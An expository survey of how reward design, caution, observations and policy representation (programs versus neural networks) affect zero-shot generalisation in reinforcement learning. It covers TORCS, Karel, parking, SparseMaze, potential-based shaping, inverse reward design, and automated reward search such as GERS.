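Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also fail on new tracks if the search found programs that earned more reward in training. On G-Track-1, the program's reward per step was 115.32, which is 97% of the network's 118.39, so there was little left to gain. On Aalborg, the program earned only 77% as much as the network, so the conjecture is more plausible there.

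Several experiments could separate these explanations. One would keep β at 1 and limit the car's top speed, and another would double only the penalty on the angle or only the penalty on distance from the centre. Training with more than two values of β would show whether generalisation improves steadily as the car slows down.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Changing β differs from the best-known way of adding to a reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, which means giving extra rewards to guide learning. Their potential-based shaping is the bonus mentioned earlier that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With Φ(s) as the potential of state s, it adds

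$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discounted sum of these additions over an episode is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

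For example, in an episode with γ at 0.9 and potentials of 0, 5, 10 and finally 0, the discounted additions to the reward are 4.5, 3.6 and −8.1. The penalty at the last step exactly cancels the two earlier bonuses.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a different policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses without this form.

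Changing β can alter the optimal policy. In the earlier example, suppose the car could only stop or keep driving at the same speed, angle and distance from the centre. Driving earns 24 per step with β = 1, which makes it better than stopping, but −0.4 with β = 0.5, which makes it worse. Adding a potential-based term could not reverse the choice.

Changing β can therefore affect generalisation by changing what counts as good driving on the training track. Potential-based shaping can affect it only by changing how the learner reaches a good policy, and which policy it ends up with if it stops early or if several are equally good. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for learners that estimate the value of each action, adding the shaping reward produces the same updates as starting with the potential already included in the estimates.

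Rewards can be useful even if they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested shaping on a running humanoid robot, points out that most successful uses of RL in robotics rely on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

### When caution should help

Rewarding caution should help when the test requires the same kind of safe behaviour as training but leaves less room for error. Staying near the centre and slowing down are useful on almost any track, so a policy can learn them on easy bends and still benefit on harder ones. However, it cannot learn a special response to hairpins from the reward if the training track has no hairpins.

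Policies need less caution when the test track is easier. In the 2019 experiments, DDPG policies trained without a cautious reward on E-Road or Aalborg finished G-Track in a median of 92 and 91 seconds, respectively. Difficulty is not a single scale, though, since most of the policies trained on Aalborg still crashed on E-Road.

Caution also shouldn't help much when the test requires a different manoeuvre. In the parking task, for example, Rajabpour and colleagues ended the episode after any unsafe action and gave the agent a penalty of twice the maximum episode length, but the DQN policies still usually failed in the tighter test spaces. A manoeuvre that avoids the neighbouring cars in a space of 12 units incurs no penalty, so the penalty doesn't train the policy to find one that would also work in 11.

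Too much caution can keep a policy from completing its task. If β were 0, the TORCS reward could never be positive, and a parked car would get the highest possible return. Even a mild preference for slowness would hurt performance in the KAGE-Bench platform game, where success requires covering nearly the greatest possible distance in a fixed time.

A direct penalty for danger can also make generalisation worse. *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes a small robot car trained on simulated racetracks. When the reward combined throttle with penalties for collisions and for approaching the track's edge, the car avoided walls excessively, drove slower laps, and overfitted in a way that limited exploration. A reward equal to the square of the throttle, with no collision penalty, worked better in simulation. The episode ended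 if the car touched the boundary, which still discouraged crashes because the car lost any later reward.

That policy then failed on the real robot. It had learned to flick the steering from side to side, which exploited flaws in the simulated physics and was impossible at the real robot's sampling rate. Adding a penalty for sharp steering reversals fixed the problem, and the new policy worked on the real robot without further training. In this case, caution in steering helped, but the penalties for being near a wall were counterproductive.

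### Caution about what the reward leaves out

In TORCS, the designer decides in advance that crooked, off-centre driving is risky. Other methods make the agent cautious about situations the designer never considered. In Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues' *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the agent treats the reward it was given as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete definition of it.

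"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that should reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests the reward on maps that contain only dirt and grass, then deploys the robot where there is also lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it produce identical behaviour on the training maps. The designer's choice of reward is therefore not evidence of how the robot should treat lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

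Write a reward as a weighted sum $w^\top\phi$, where φ counts features such as steps on grass and w contains their weights. Given the designer's weights $\tilde{w}$, the probability that the true weights are w is

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\kappa\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average feature count of the behaviour that the designer's reward produces in the training environment, and κ is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards. P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the designer's choice. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give a high score to any behaviour. If the training environment has no lava, the lava feature count is always 0, so the lava weight doesn't affect how well w explains the designer's choice and stays uncertain.

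The robot then samples several sets of weights and plans the route with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{w} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Suppose each step on dirt gives a reward of −1, and the sampled rewards for a step on lava are −10, −1 and 5. A direct route has three steps on dirt and one on lava, and a detour has seven on dirt. The lava rewards average −2, so the direct route scores −5 on average and beats the detour's −7. In the worst case the direct route scores −13, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

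Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward literally, including when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical features for each cell. The task was much harder when the robot first sorted each cell into one of the familiar types, because it could classify lava as the target.

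The researchers acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected things of value, such as a pot of gold. The robot must also plan a new route on the test map, so its caution is introduced after training, whereas the TORCS policy keeps the behaviour it has learned.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) also uses uncertainty about the reward, but represents it with many neural networks trained to predict rewards in familiar situations. Their predictions tend to be similar in those situations and differ elsewhere. The method repeatedly samples N networks and improves the policy using the k whose predicted rewards give it the lowest return. With k at 1 and N at 20, it uses the worst of 20 predictions, and with k equal to N it uses the average.

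One experiment used a small driving game that gives a reward of 1 for each space the car moves forward and subtracts twice the car's speed when it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches beside the road, but in the new environment they also appear on the road. Some of the networks predict a large penalty for hitting obstacles on the road too. With the reward for speed unchanged, policies that gave more weight to the worst predictions drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while those that used the average drove at nearly full speed.

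In another test, the agent earned 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0.25 for asking for help. It was then shown pictures of clothing. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues computed the policy for each picture separately, the most cautious version asked for help 89% of the time, 46 times as often as a policy based on a single network's predictions. It asked only 29% of the time when they optimised one policy for all the pictures together. Networks trained on just 1% of the images, with slightly noisy rewards, did not produce this caution because they had not yet learned that asking for help always gives the same small reward.

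Both methods assume that the agent knows how its actions affect the new environment, and are cautious only about the reward. That assumption is unsuitable for a car on a slippery road, where the main uncertainty is how the car will move. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings (2020)* describes an agent that uses a learned model of the dynamics to choose low-risk actions, and updates the model from experience. In the hardest version of a driving task, only a variant that avoided dangerous states made the turn. A variant that was cautious about low rewards started badly in some tests but improved considerably. These agents continued to learn in the test environments, so the results are stronger evidence that caution helps adaptation than that it helps zero-shot generalisation.

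## Programs and neural networks compared

The TORCS results bear on a dispute about whether policies written as programs generalise better than neural networks. Between 2018 and 2021, three research groups reported that programs generalise better in TORCS, a parking task and Karel. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined these tasks and found that much of the advantage came from what the policies observed and what they were rewarded for.

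### The case for programs

A programmatic policy is a short program in a small language that the designer chooses for the task. In 2018, Verma and colleagues argued that such a language builds in assumptions about what a good policy looks like, which the learner can rely on when it generalises. The language also rules out many bad policies before the search begins, and software can prove facts about a short program that it cannot prove about a large network. In a survey of methods that combine neural networks with program search, Chaudhuri, Ellis and Polozov describe a language's restrictions as a form of regularisation, which discourages a learner from fitting accidents of its training data.

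The program that controls the accelerator in TORCS is a good example. It reads only two of the 29 sensors, the car's distance from the centre line and the engine speed. In ordinary words, it has three lines:

1. If the distance from the centre line is between −0.001 and 0.001, set the target engine speed g to 0.44.
2. Otherwise, set g to 0.40.
3. Set the accelerator to

$$3.97\,(g - e_t) + 0.01\sum_{i=0}^{4}(g - e_{t-i}) + 48.79\,(e_{t-1} - e_t)$$

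Here $e_t$ is the current engine speed. In the third line, the first term pushes the engine towards the target, the second corrects an error that has persisted over the last five readings, and the third resists sudden changes. Engineers call this a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller.

If the target is 0.40 and the last five readings were all 0.35, the command is about 0.20. If the engine had instead just sped up from a steady 0.345 to 0.35, the command would be about −0.04, because the third term outweighs the other two. The program does not refer to any particular bend, so it cannot memorise the track.

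The program relied on two sensors but withstood missing readings better than the neural network did. When Verma and colleagues blocked readings from those sensors with a probability of 50%, the program drove 1,976 metres on its training track before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the neural network.

### How the search finds a program

Adding an "if" to a program is not a small numerical change, so gradient descent cannot make it directly. NDPS gets around this by using a trained network as a guide:

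1. Train a neural policy with DDPG.
2. Build a starting program that imitates it.
3. Drive a lap with the program, record the sensor readings, and compute what the network would have done at each one.
4. Among programs with a similar structure, choose the one whose actions are closest to the network's, and tune its constants.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

A program that strays from the network's path reaches positions that the network never visited, and step 3 supplies the right actions there. Without that step, NDPS searched for 12 hours and found no program that could finish a lap. It also found none when Verma and colleagues removed the "sketch", a template that limits the program to switching between PID controllers, so the designers had supplied a good part of the solution. A single controller could still finish laps when only the "if" statements were removed,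 though it was 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track and six seconds slower on Aalborg.

NDPS imitates one fixed network, and loses performance when no program matches that network well. In each round, PROPEL, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a neural correction to the current program, trains the correction by gradient descent to earn more reward, and then searches for a new program that imitates the sum of the two. The next round starts from the new program.

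LEAPS, the method of Trivedi and colleagues, generates Karel programs with loops and conditions. It first trains an encoder and a decoder on 35,000 random programs, so that each program is represented by a list of numbers and programs that behave alike have similar lists. For a new task, it decodes a batch of lists into programs, runs them, and draws the next batch from near the lists whose programs earned the most reward.

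Programmatic state machines add memory. The policy is always in one of a few modes, each with its own simple rule for acting, and conditions on the observation switch it from one mode to another. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, developed them for tasks that repeat a manoeuvre. Their method produced this policy for driving out of a space between two parked cars:

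| Mode | Action | Switching condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive forward and to the left | Within 0.31 of the car in front: go to mode 2. Far enough out of the space: go to mode 3 |
| 2 | Reverse and to the right | Within 0.33 of the car behind: go to mode 1 |
| 3 | Drive forward and to the right | Parallel to the lane: stop |

A tighter space requires more switches between modes 1 and 2, but no new rule. To find such a policy, a "teacher" first plans a sequence of actions for each starting position, using a model of how the car moves. A "student" then looks for one state machine that reproduces all the plans. The teacher plans again, this time favouring plans the student can imitate, and the cycle repeats.

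### Inputs, rewards and how hard the policy is optimised

By changing the observations and rewards as described earlier, Rajabpour and colleagues got networks to generalise on most of the Karel tasks and in TORCS. They attribute much of the programs' success to sparsity. A condition in a program often tests a single variable, as in the parking policy, whereas a network usually connects every input to every decision and can learn to rely on spurious features.

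The 2019 PROPEL experiments offer some support for their conjecture that programs would also fail on new tracks if the search optimised them better for the training track. PROPEL started from a hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed on the five tracks. Training cut the median lap time on G-Track from 313 seconds to 94, but it also made the programs generalise less well. When Verma and colleagues tested the trained programs on other tracks, more than half of the programs crashed in each of 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track.

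DDPG networks did worse, with most of them crashing in 18 of the 20 combinations. The comparison favours the programs, though, because most of the networks had never learned to finish a lap in training on two of the five tracks, and none of them had a hand-written controller to start from.

### Two conditions for generalisation

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* replaces the contest between programs and networks with two conditions. The first, expressivity, is that the policies available to the learner include one that generalises. The second, discoverability, is that the search can find it. In symbols, let Π be the set of policies that a representation can express, G the set of policies that succeed in the test environments, and A(D) the policy that the search algorithm returns after training on contexts from D. The conditions are

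$$\Pi \cap G \neq \varnothing \qquad \text{and} \qquad A(D_{\text{train}}) \in G$$

In the Karel staircase task, for example, the robot has to repeat four actions, and its sensors give the same readings at two of the positions along the way. The scores are for the small training grid.

| Policy | Can express the routine? | Search finds it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without memory, local view only | No | No | Not tested |
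| LSTM, local view | Yes | No | 0.13 |
| Network without memory, local view and last action | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Program, best of 64 random picks from the LEAPS space | Yes | No | 0.18 |
| Program, full LEAPS search | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |

The last two rows use the same language, so a suitable language does not by itself make a good program easy to find. On Harvester, too, the search by Trivedi and colleagues reached only 0.45, although they wrote a program by hand that solves the task. They also asked people without expertise to improve LEAPS programs for Harvester and two other tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, which means that much better programs were close to the ones the search had found.

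Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, found that searching directly among programs works significantly better than searching among LEAPS's lists of numbers. A search among the lists was more likely to stop at a local maximum, a program that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best overall.

As for expressivity, the 2026 version of Rajabpour and colleagues' work argues that the languages in earlier studies covered much the same policies as neural networks do. A program from Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, makes the point vividly. It balances a pole on a moving cart and earns the maximum score:

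$$\text{if } -0.16 - 0.31f_0 - 2.1f_1 - 6.6f_2 - 2.3f_3 > 0 \text{ then left, else right}$$

The four inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A weighted sum followed by a threshold is also the simplest neural network, with a single unit, so the program and network versions of this policy differ only in notation.

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether optimal programs for grid worlds exist in a given language and, if so, how large they have to be. Longer programs are also harder to find, because the number of candidate programs grows very quickly with length.

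#### Why a search can miss the right policy

The second condition can fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. The LSTM on the staircase did not reach a good score even in training, so it needed a problem that was easier to optimise.

The robot that walks to a red mat does not have this difficulty. In its training buildings, following the mat and recognising the exit both earn a perfect return, so a search that scores policies only by return cannot distinguish the one that generalises. Selecting that policy requires another criterion, such as a preference for short programs, or an observation that leaves out the mat. With this problem in mind, Inala and colleagues asked in 2020 for policies that are "realizable", which corresponds to expressivity, and "identifiable", which means that limited data are enough to pick out the right policy.

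In TORCS, the original reward scores fast driving above careful driving, so a better search may find a policy that generalises less well. To get one that generalises, the designer has to change the reward.

The two conditions help designers diagnose failures but not predict them. A designer can often check expressivity by writing a solution by hand, but usually has to run the training to find out whether it will reach that solution.

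### Parking and the choice of metric

Neither kind of policy did well on the parking task. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 DQN policies with 12.0 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, then tested them with 11.0 to 12.0 units. They ran each policy from 100 starting situations in each range.

| Measure | State machines, training → test | DQN, training → test |
|---|---|---|
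| Average success rate | 26% → 16% | 86% → 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 starts | 2 of 30 → 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 → 0 of 15 |

DQN has slightly higher average test success, but the state machines have a smaller generalisation gap, and more of them solved every test start.

Two perfect policies are weak evidence that the kind of policy matters. If it made no difference and two of the 45 solved every test start, both would be state machines 44% of the time. Comparing only the policies that solved every training start is more informative, because a designer could identify these before deployment. Both state machines in this group solved every test start, and none of the six DQN policies did. Chance alone would produce that split once in 28 times, which is suggestive for a group of only eight.

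The average is also raised by two state machines that solved the task perfectly. The other 28 solved about 21% of the training starts and 10% of the test starts. Inala and colleagues had reported that their method solved all of their benchmarks. The new runs confirm that a state machine can solve this one, but the search found a solution in only two of 30 runs.

Rajabpour and colleagues think that a recurrent network could also represent the solution, and that even a decision tree could if it received the last action. When the car is halfway between its neighbours, the policy can use the last action to determine whether the car is on its way forwards or backwards. However, the researchers found no neural policy that generalised every time it learned the training task.

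The state machine also learns from a teacher that plans with a model of the car's motion, while DQN learns by trial and error. To suit DQN, Rajabpour and colleagues had to add a reward that penalises distance from the exit and unsafe actions. They also limited DQN to a small set of evenly spaced action values. A different reward or finer control might change DQN's score, so the result does not establish a limit on what networks can learn on this task.

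### A maze for programs

Rajabpour and colleagues intended SparseMaze as a benchmark on which programs should have a real advantage. The recurrent PPO policy scored only about 0.1 on it, even at the training size.

For the programs they used FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs, the computer runs and scores them, and the model tries to improve on the best. After 21 rounds, it produced a program that scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 training mazes and the 100×100 test mazes. The program uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths:

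1. Put the starting cell in a queue.
2. Take the first cell out of the queue. If it holds the marker, return the path that led there.
3. Otherwise, add each open neighbour that has not been in the queue before, together with the path to it.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The queue releases nearer cells before farther ones, so the first path to reach the marker is a shortest path. The method works in a maze of any size because the queue and the list of visited cells can grow, whereas the recurrent network's memory was limited to 64 numbers.

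The scores may reflect a difference in observations as well as in memory. The program reads the complete map of walls, the robot's position and the marker's position, so it can plan the whole route before the first move. This lets it use breadth-first search, which jumps between cells that may be far apart, something a robot walking through the maze cannot do. The network has only the local view and its last action. Rajabpour and colleagues criticise earlier work for the same kind of unequal comparison, but here the program has the advantage.

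The program's score also comes from a single run of FunSearch, while the network's comes from 30 seeds. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm, so the language model probably reproduced it from its training data instead of arriving at it through the reward.

SparseMaze therefore shows that a program with a map can solve mazes that a network without one did not learn to solve. A fairer test would give both the map or restrict both to the local view. A program with the local view would have to explore by moving through the maze and remember the way back from each dead end, for instance by storing its moves in a stack, a list from which it removes the latest entry first. Rajabpour and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of concept, and the idea behind it is reasonable because recurrent networks often have trouble learning to use stacks and queues.

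### How the claim changed

In the June 2025 preprint, a position paper in defence of programs, Rajabpour and colleagues argued that common benchmarks undervalue programmatic policies because networks can do well on those benchmarks after a few changes to training. They called for tasks that require stacks or queues, which could reveal the advantages of programs. On Parking, they concluded that the programs generalised slightly better.

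*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, the version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), changes the emphasis. It attributes much of the reported gap to uncontrolled experimental factors and concludes that neural policies "can match or exceed" programs on TORCS, Karel and Parking. For Parking, the 2025 figures support "match" on average test success, but not on the number of policies that solve every test start. The paper still proposes SparseMaze as the benchmark, but its main recommendation is now to ask whether a representation can express the solution and whether the learner can find it.

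This criticism comes from within the field. Levi Lelis, who co-wrote it, also worked on the program search that outperformed LEAPS. In July 2025, Lelis organised the ICML workshop *Programmatic Representations for Agent Learning* with Shao-Hua Sun, who co-wrote LEAPS, and others. The workshop's description still lists improved generalisation as a benefit of programs, alongside interpretability and efficiency.

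Other researchers now favour programs more for their interpretability. Hu and colleagues want programs that people can read and edit and that perform about as well as neural policies, and their main concern is how to find them. An earlier method blends many programs, each with its own probability, so that they can be trained by gradient descent, then keeps only the most likely one. If that program has a probability of 0.6, the other 40% of the blend is discarded. On one task with a simulated four-legged robot, performance fell sharply at this step and did not recover during the remaining half of training. *DiPRL* instead penalises uncertainty about the program's structure throughout training, so that little of the blend is left to discard.

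*EliteTable* (2026), a system that improves a policy by revising its source code, acknowledges the problem more directly. It states that judging program search against neural training requires matched comparisons, which it does not make. It also warns that a language model may have seen solutions to well-known tasks during training. This concern applies equally to the maze program.

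## Searching automatically for a better training reward

Rajabpour and colleagues chose the cautious TORCS reward by hand, but a program could do this automatically by training policies with several different weights on forward progress and keeping the weight whose policies drive best. The choice would depend on which tracks the program used to compare the policies, because the original weight gave faster laps on the training tracks and the cautious one did better on new tracks. To find a reward that generalises, the search needs some information from outside the training environment.

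### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this kind of search a general form. They treat the training reward as one more setting of the learner, and judge it by how well the learner then does on the designer's own measure. A later article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), states the problem as

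$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, c \rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, and A(r) is the learner trained with reward r. The history h records everything that learner does in environment c, and F(h) is its score on the task. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes the task reward, the optimal reward cannot do worse than the task reward on average. That guarantee holds only for the distribution D and only if the search finds the optimum.

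Their Hungry-Thirsty experiment shows how the two rewards can differ. Food is always available in one corner of a 6×6 grid and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. The agent scores 1 for every step on which it is not hungry, and each meal lasts one step. It cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Drinking adds nothing to the score directly. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on an agent that learned each environment from scratch, and this one did best:

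| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, being thirsty as well lowers its reward by a further 0.04 per step. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on hunger included such a penalty. But when the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

The reward can encode the need for water, which is the same in every environment, but the agent has to learn the water's location each time because it varies. The score F also covers all of the agent's learning in each environment. For zero-shot generalisation, the designer would instead score the finished policy in environments where it has not trained.

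### Why the task reward may not be the best one to train on

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a different reward helps because the learner is limited. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors, and plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. It may need to look eight steps ahead to find a worm. If it looks fewer steps ahead, all its actions can seem equally worthless, and it then moves at random.

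Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently from its current position. At intermediate planning horizons, the bonus helped the bird eat more worms, sometimes as many as if it had planned two steps further ahead. The bonus made no difference when the bird did not plan at all or could plan at least eight steps ahead.

They conjecture that an unlimited learner never needs a reward other than the task reward. That is plausible when the learner is scored in the environment where it learns, but not necessarily in a zero-shot test, because even a perfect learner cannot learn about sharper bends from a TORCS track that has none.

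A reward tuned in one environment can also be useful in another. Sorg and colleagues ran a further experiment in a grid with a dark room where the agent could not tell two cells apart. The best reward penalised places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so the agent learned to walk around the room. They then used the same reward in a grid where a powerful fan replaced the dark room. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under a reward tuned for the fan and 0.034 under the task reward. Only the reward carried over, since the agent learned its policy for the new grid from scratch.

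### How GERS works

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies reward search directly to unseen dynamics. Its method, GERS, is for developers who can train freely in a few environments but receive only a total score from others. For example, a security company might train an agent to find weaknesses in its own test network. A client could then run the agent on a private copy of its live network and send back only the total score.

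GERS adds a weighted sum of features to the task reward r:

$$\hat{r}_\nu(s, a) = r(s, a) + \nu^\top \phi(s, a)$$

The features φ are the normalised state variables and action values, and ν contains their weights. A negative weight on forward speed, for instance, would act much like the reduced reward for progress in TORCS. Because the sum is linear, it cannot penalise drifting to both sides of a centre line, which the TORCS reward does. Unlike potential-based shaping, the sum can change which policy is optimal.

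The method has two levels of optimisation. At the lower level, PPO looks for the policy parameters θ that earn the most shaped reward in the N training environments:

$$\theta^*(\nu) = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\, c_i}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_\nu(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

At the upper level, the search looks for the weights whose policy earns the most task reward in the validation environments:

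$$\nu^* = \arg\max_\nu J_{\text{val}}\left(\pi_{\theta^*(\nu)}\right)$$

Here $J_{\text{val}}$ is the average undiscounted total of the original reward. The upper level uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. CMA-ES needs only the candidates' scores, so it requires no other data from the validation environments.

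In the experiments, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Train a policy with PPO on the task reward for 30 million steps.
2. Draw 60 sets of reward weights with CMA-ES.
3. For each set, copy the current policy and train the copy for 81,920 steps on the shaped reward.
4. Run each of the 60 policies for four episodes in each of 25 validation environments, and record its average score.
5. Update the CMA-ES distribution from the ranking.
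6. Make the best of the 60 policies the current policy, and repeat from step 2 for up to 100 rounds.

Starting from the current policy greatly reduces the amount of training needed, but it also means that candidate rewards are not tested on whether they can train a policy from scratch.

### Results on altered bodies and floors

Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In InvertedPendulum, the policy balances a pole, and they varied mass and gravity. In Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, the policy moves a body with one, two or four legs respectively, and they varied the mass of the torso and the friction of the floor. They multiplied these settings by factors between 0.1 and 3, but trained the policies only with the normal values.

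They compared GERS with the plain PPO policy from step 1 and with domain randomisation, which trains a policy in a randomly chosen environment each episode. Domain randomisation used the training environment and all 25 validation environments, with full access to what happened in them. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five runs in 100 new test environments.

| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
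|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 372 |

GERS scored higher than plain PPO on every task, with gains ranging from 19% on Ant to 169% on Hopper. It scored higher than domain randomisation on two tasks and lower on the other two. The training and validation scores appear only as curves. Test scores rose along with validation scores, which suggests that the policies did not overfit to the 25 validation environments.

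None of these differences is statistically significant after correction for the eight comparisons, but this is little evidence against the method, because five runs per method were too few for any difference to be significant. The corrected threshold is 0.00625, and with five runs per method the rank test cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.0079. GERS reached that minimum against PPO on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where its worst run beat PPO's best. A sixth run of each method would have made significance possible.

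The test environments came from the same range as the validation environments, so information about the test conditions indirectly influenced the search. Usaratniwart and colleagues also tried multipliers of up to 4.5. Returns stayed high on most tasks when one multiplier exceeded 3, but dropped considerably when both did.

Domain randomisation and GERS each had advantages in this comparison. Domain randomisation could learn from every step in the extra environments, while GERS received only scores. But GERS used up to 490 million training steps after the first 30 million, about ten times the 50 million that domain randomisation had. Domain randomisation was also limited to 26 fixed environments, whereas a developer with a simulator could normally generate new ones throughout training.

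### A better reward or repeated selection?

Besides changing the reward, GERS trains for longer than plain PPO and, in every round, keeps the policy with the best validation score. This selection could improve generalisation even if the reward never changed.

Suppose all 60 policies in a round trained on the ordinary task reward. Random variation would still make some better than others. If their validation scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the best would score about 232 above the mean on average. Part of that lead would be luck in the validation episodes, but the rest would be a real improvement that would carry over to the next round. Over 100 rounds, these improvements could add up to a large gain.

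Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the two explanations. They propose repeating the procedure with the reward fixed, but have not done so. They also found that CMA-ES did not converge. Its distribution stayed wide, but should have narrowed if the search had found a clearly better reward. They blame the short training runs, which make the ranking of rewards unreliable. Longer runs might fix the ranking but risk overfitting to the training environment.

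Changing the reward could still matter even if no single reward is best, because sixty different rewards probably produce more varied policies to select from than one reward does. Another useful test would be to train new policies from scratch on the final reward, without selection. If they generalised too, the reward itself would explain the generalisation.

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) contains the nearest existing control. It compares two searches with the same budget of up to 1,000 trained agents. One varied the weights in the reward, and the other varied learning settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. Both kept the best agent, so selection alone cannot explain a difference between them. With SAC, the reward search did better on all four simulated bodies, and its score for distance travelled by a humanoid was 489%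 higher. With PPO, it did better on only two. Faust and colleagues did not change the environment between training and evaluation, so their experiment is evidence that reward search helps agents learn a task, but not that it helps them generalise.

An earlier version of the method was tested in new environments. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained simulated robots in a 23 by 18 metre space with no moving obstacles. The search adjusted the weights on six reward terms, including distance to the goal, collisions and clearance from obstacles, and then the sizes of the network's layers. In three office buildings that were 7 to 30 times larger, the policies that steered to a goal succeeded 26% more often than the comparison methods. The reward may not explain all of this improvement, because the search also changed the network.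 The robots also observed only the distances to nearby obstacles and the relative position of the goal, and this local view may have helped in the larger buildings.

### Rewards learned across many lifetimes

The methods so far need many complete training runs because they treat each reward as a fixed candidate. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues showed how to improve an intrinsic reward by gradient ascent during a single run. If η denotes the parameters of the reward and θ′ the policy after its next update, the chain rule gives

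$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{task}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The last factor measures how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and the factor before it measures how that change in the update would have changed the task score. The method outperformed training on the task reward alone in most, but not all, of the Atari games and simulated bodies tested.

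Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended this to many lifetimes. In each lifetime, a new agent starts with a random policy and learns a new task over hundreds of episodes, and only the reward function carries over. The objective is the task reward collected over the whole lifetime:

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\, \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]\right]$$

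$\theta_0$ is the starting policy, $\mathcal{T}$ is the task, and τ is the agent's history over its lifetime of T steps. The reward function is a recurrent network that takes this history as input, so it can reward the same action differently as the agent learns. In one grid world, object B was always bad, while the values of objects A and C varied between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged each new agent to try A and C, then return to whichever was better.

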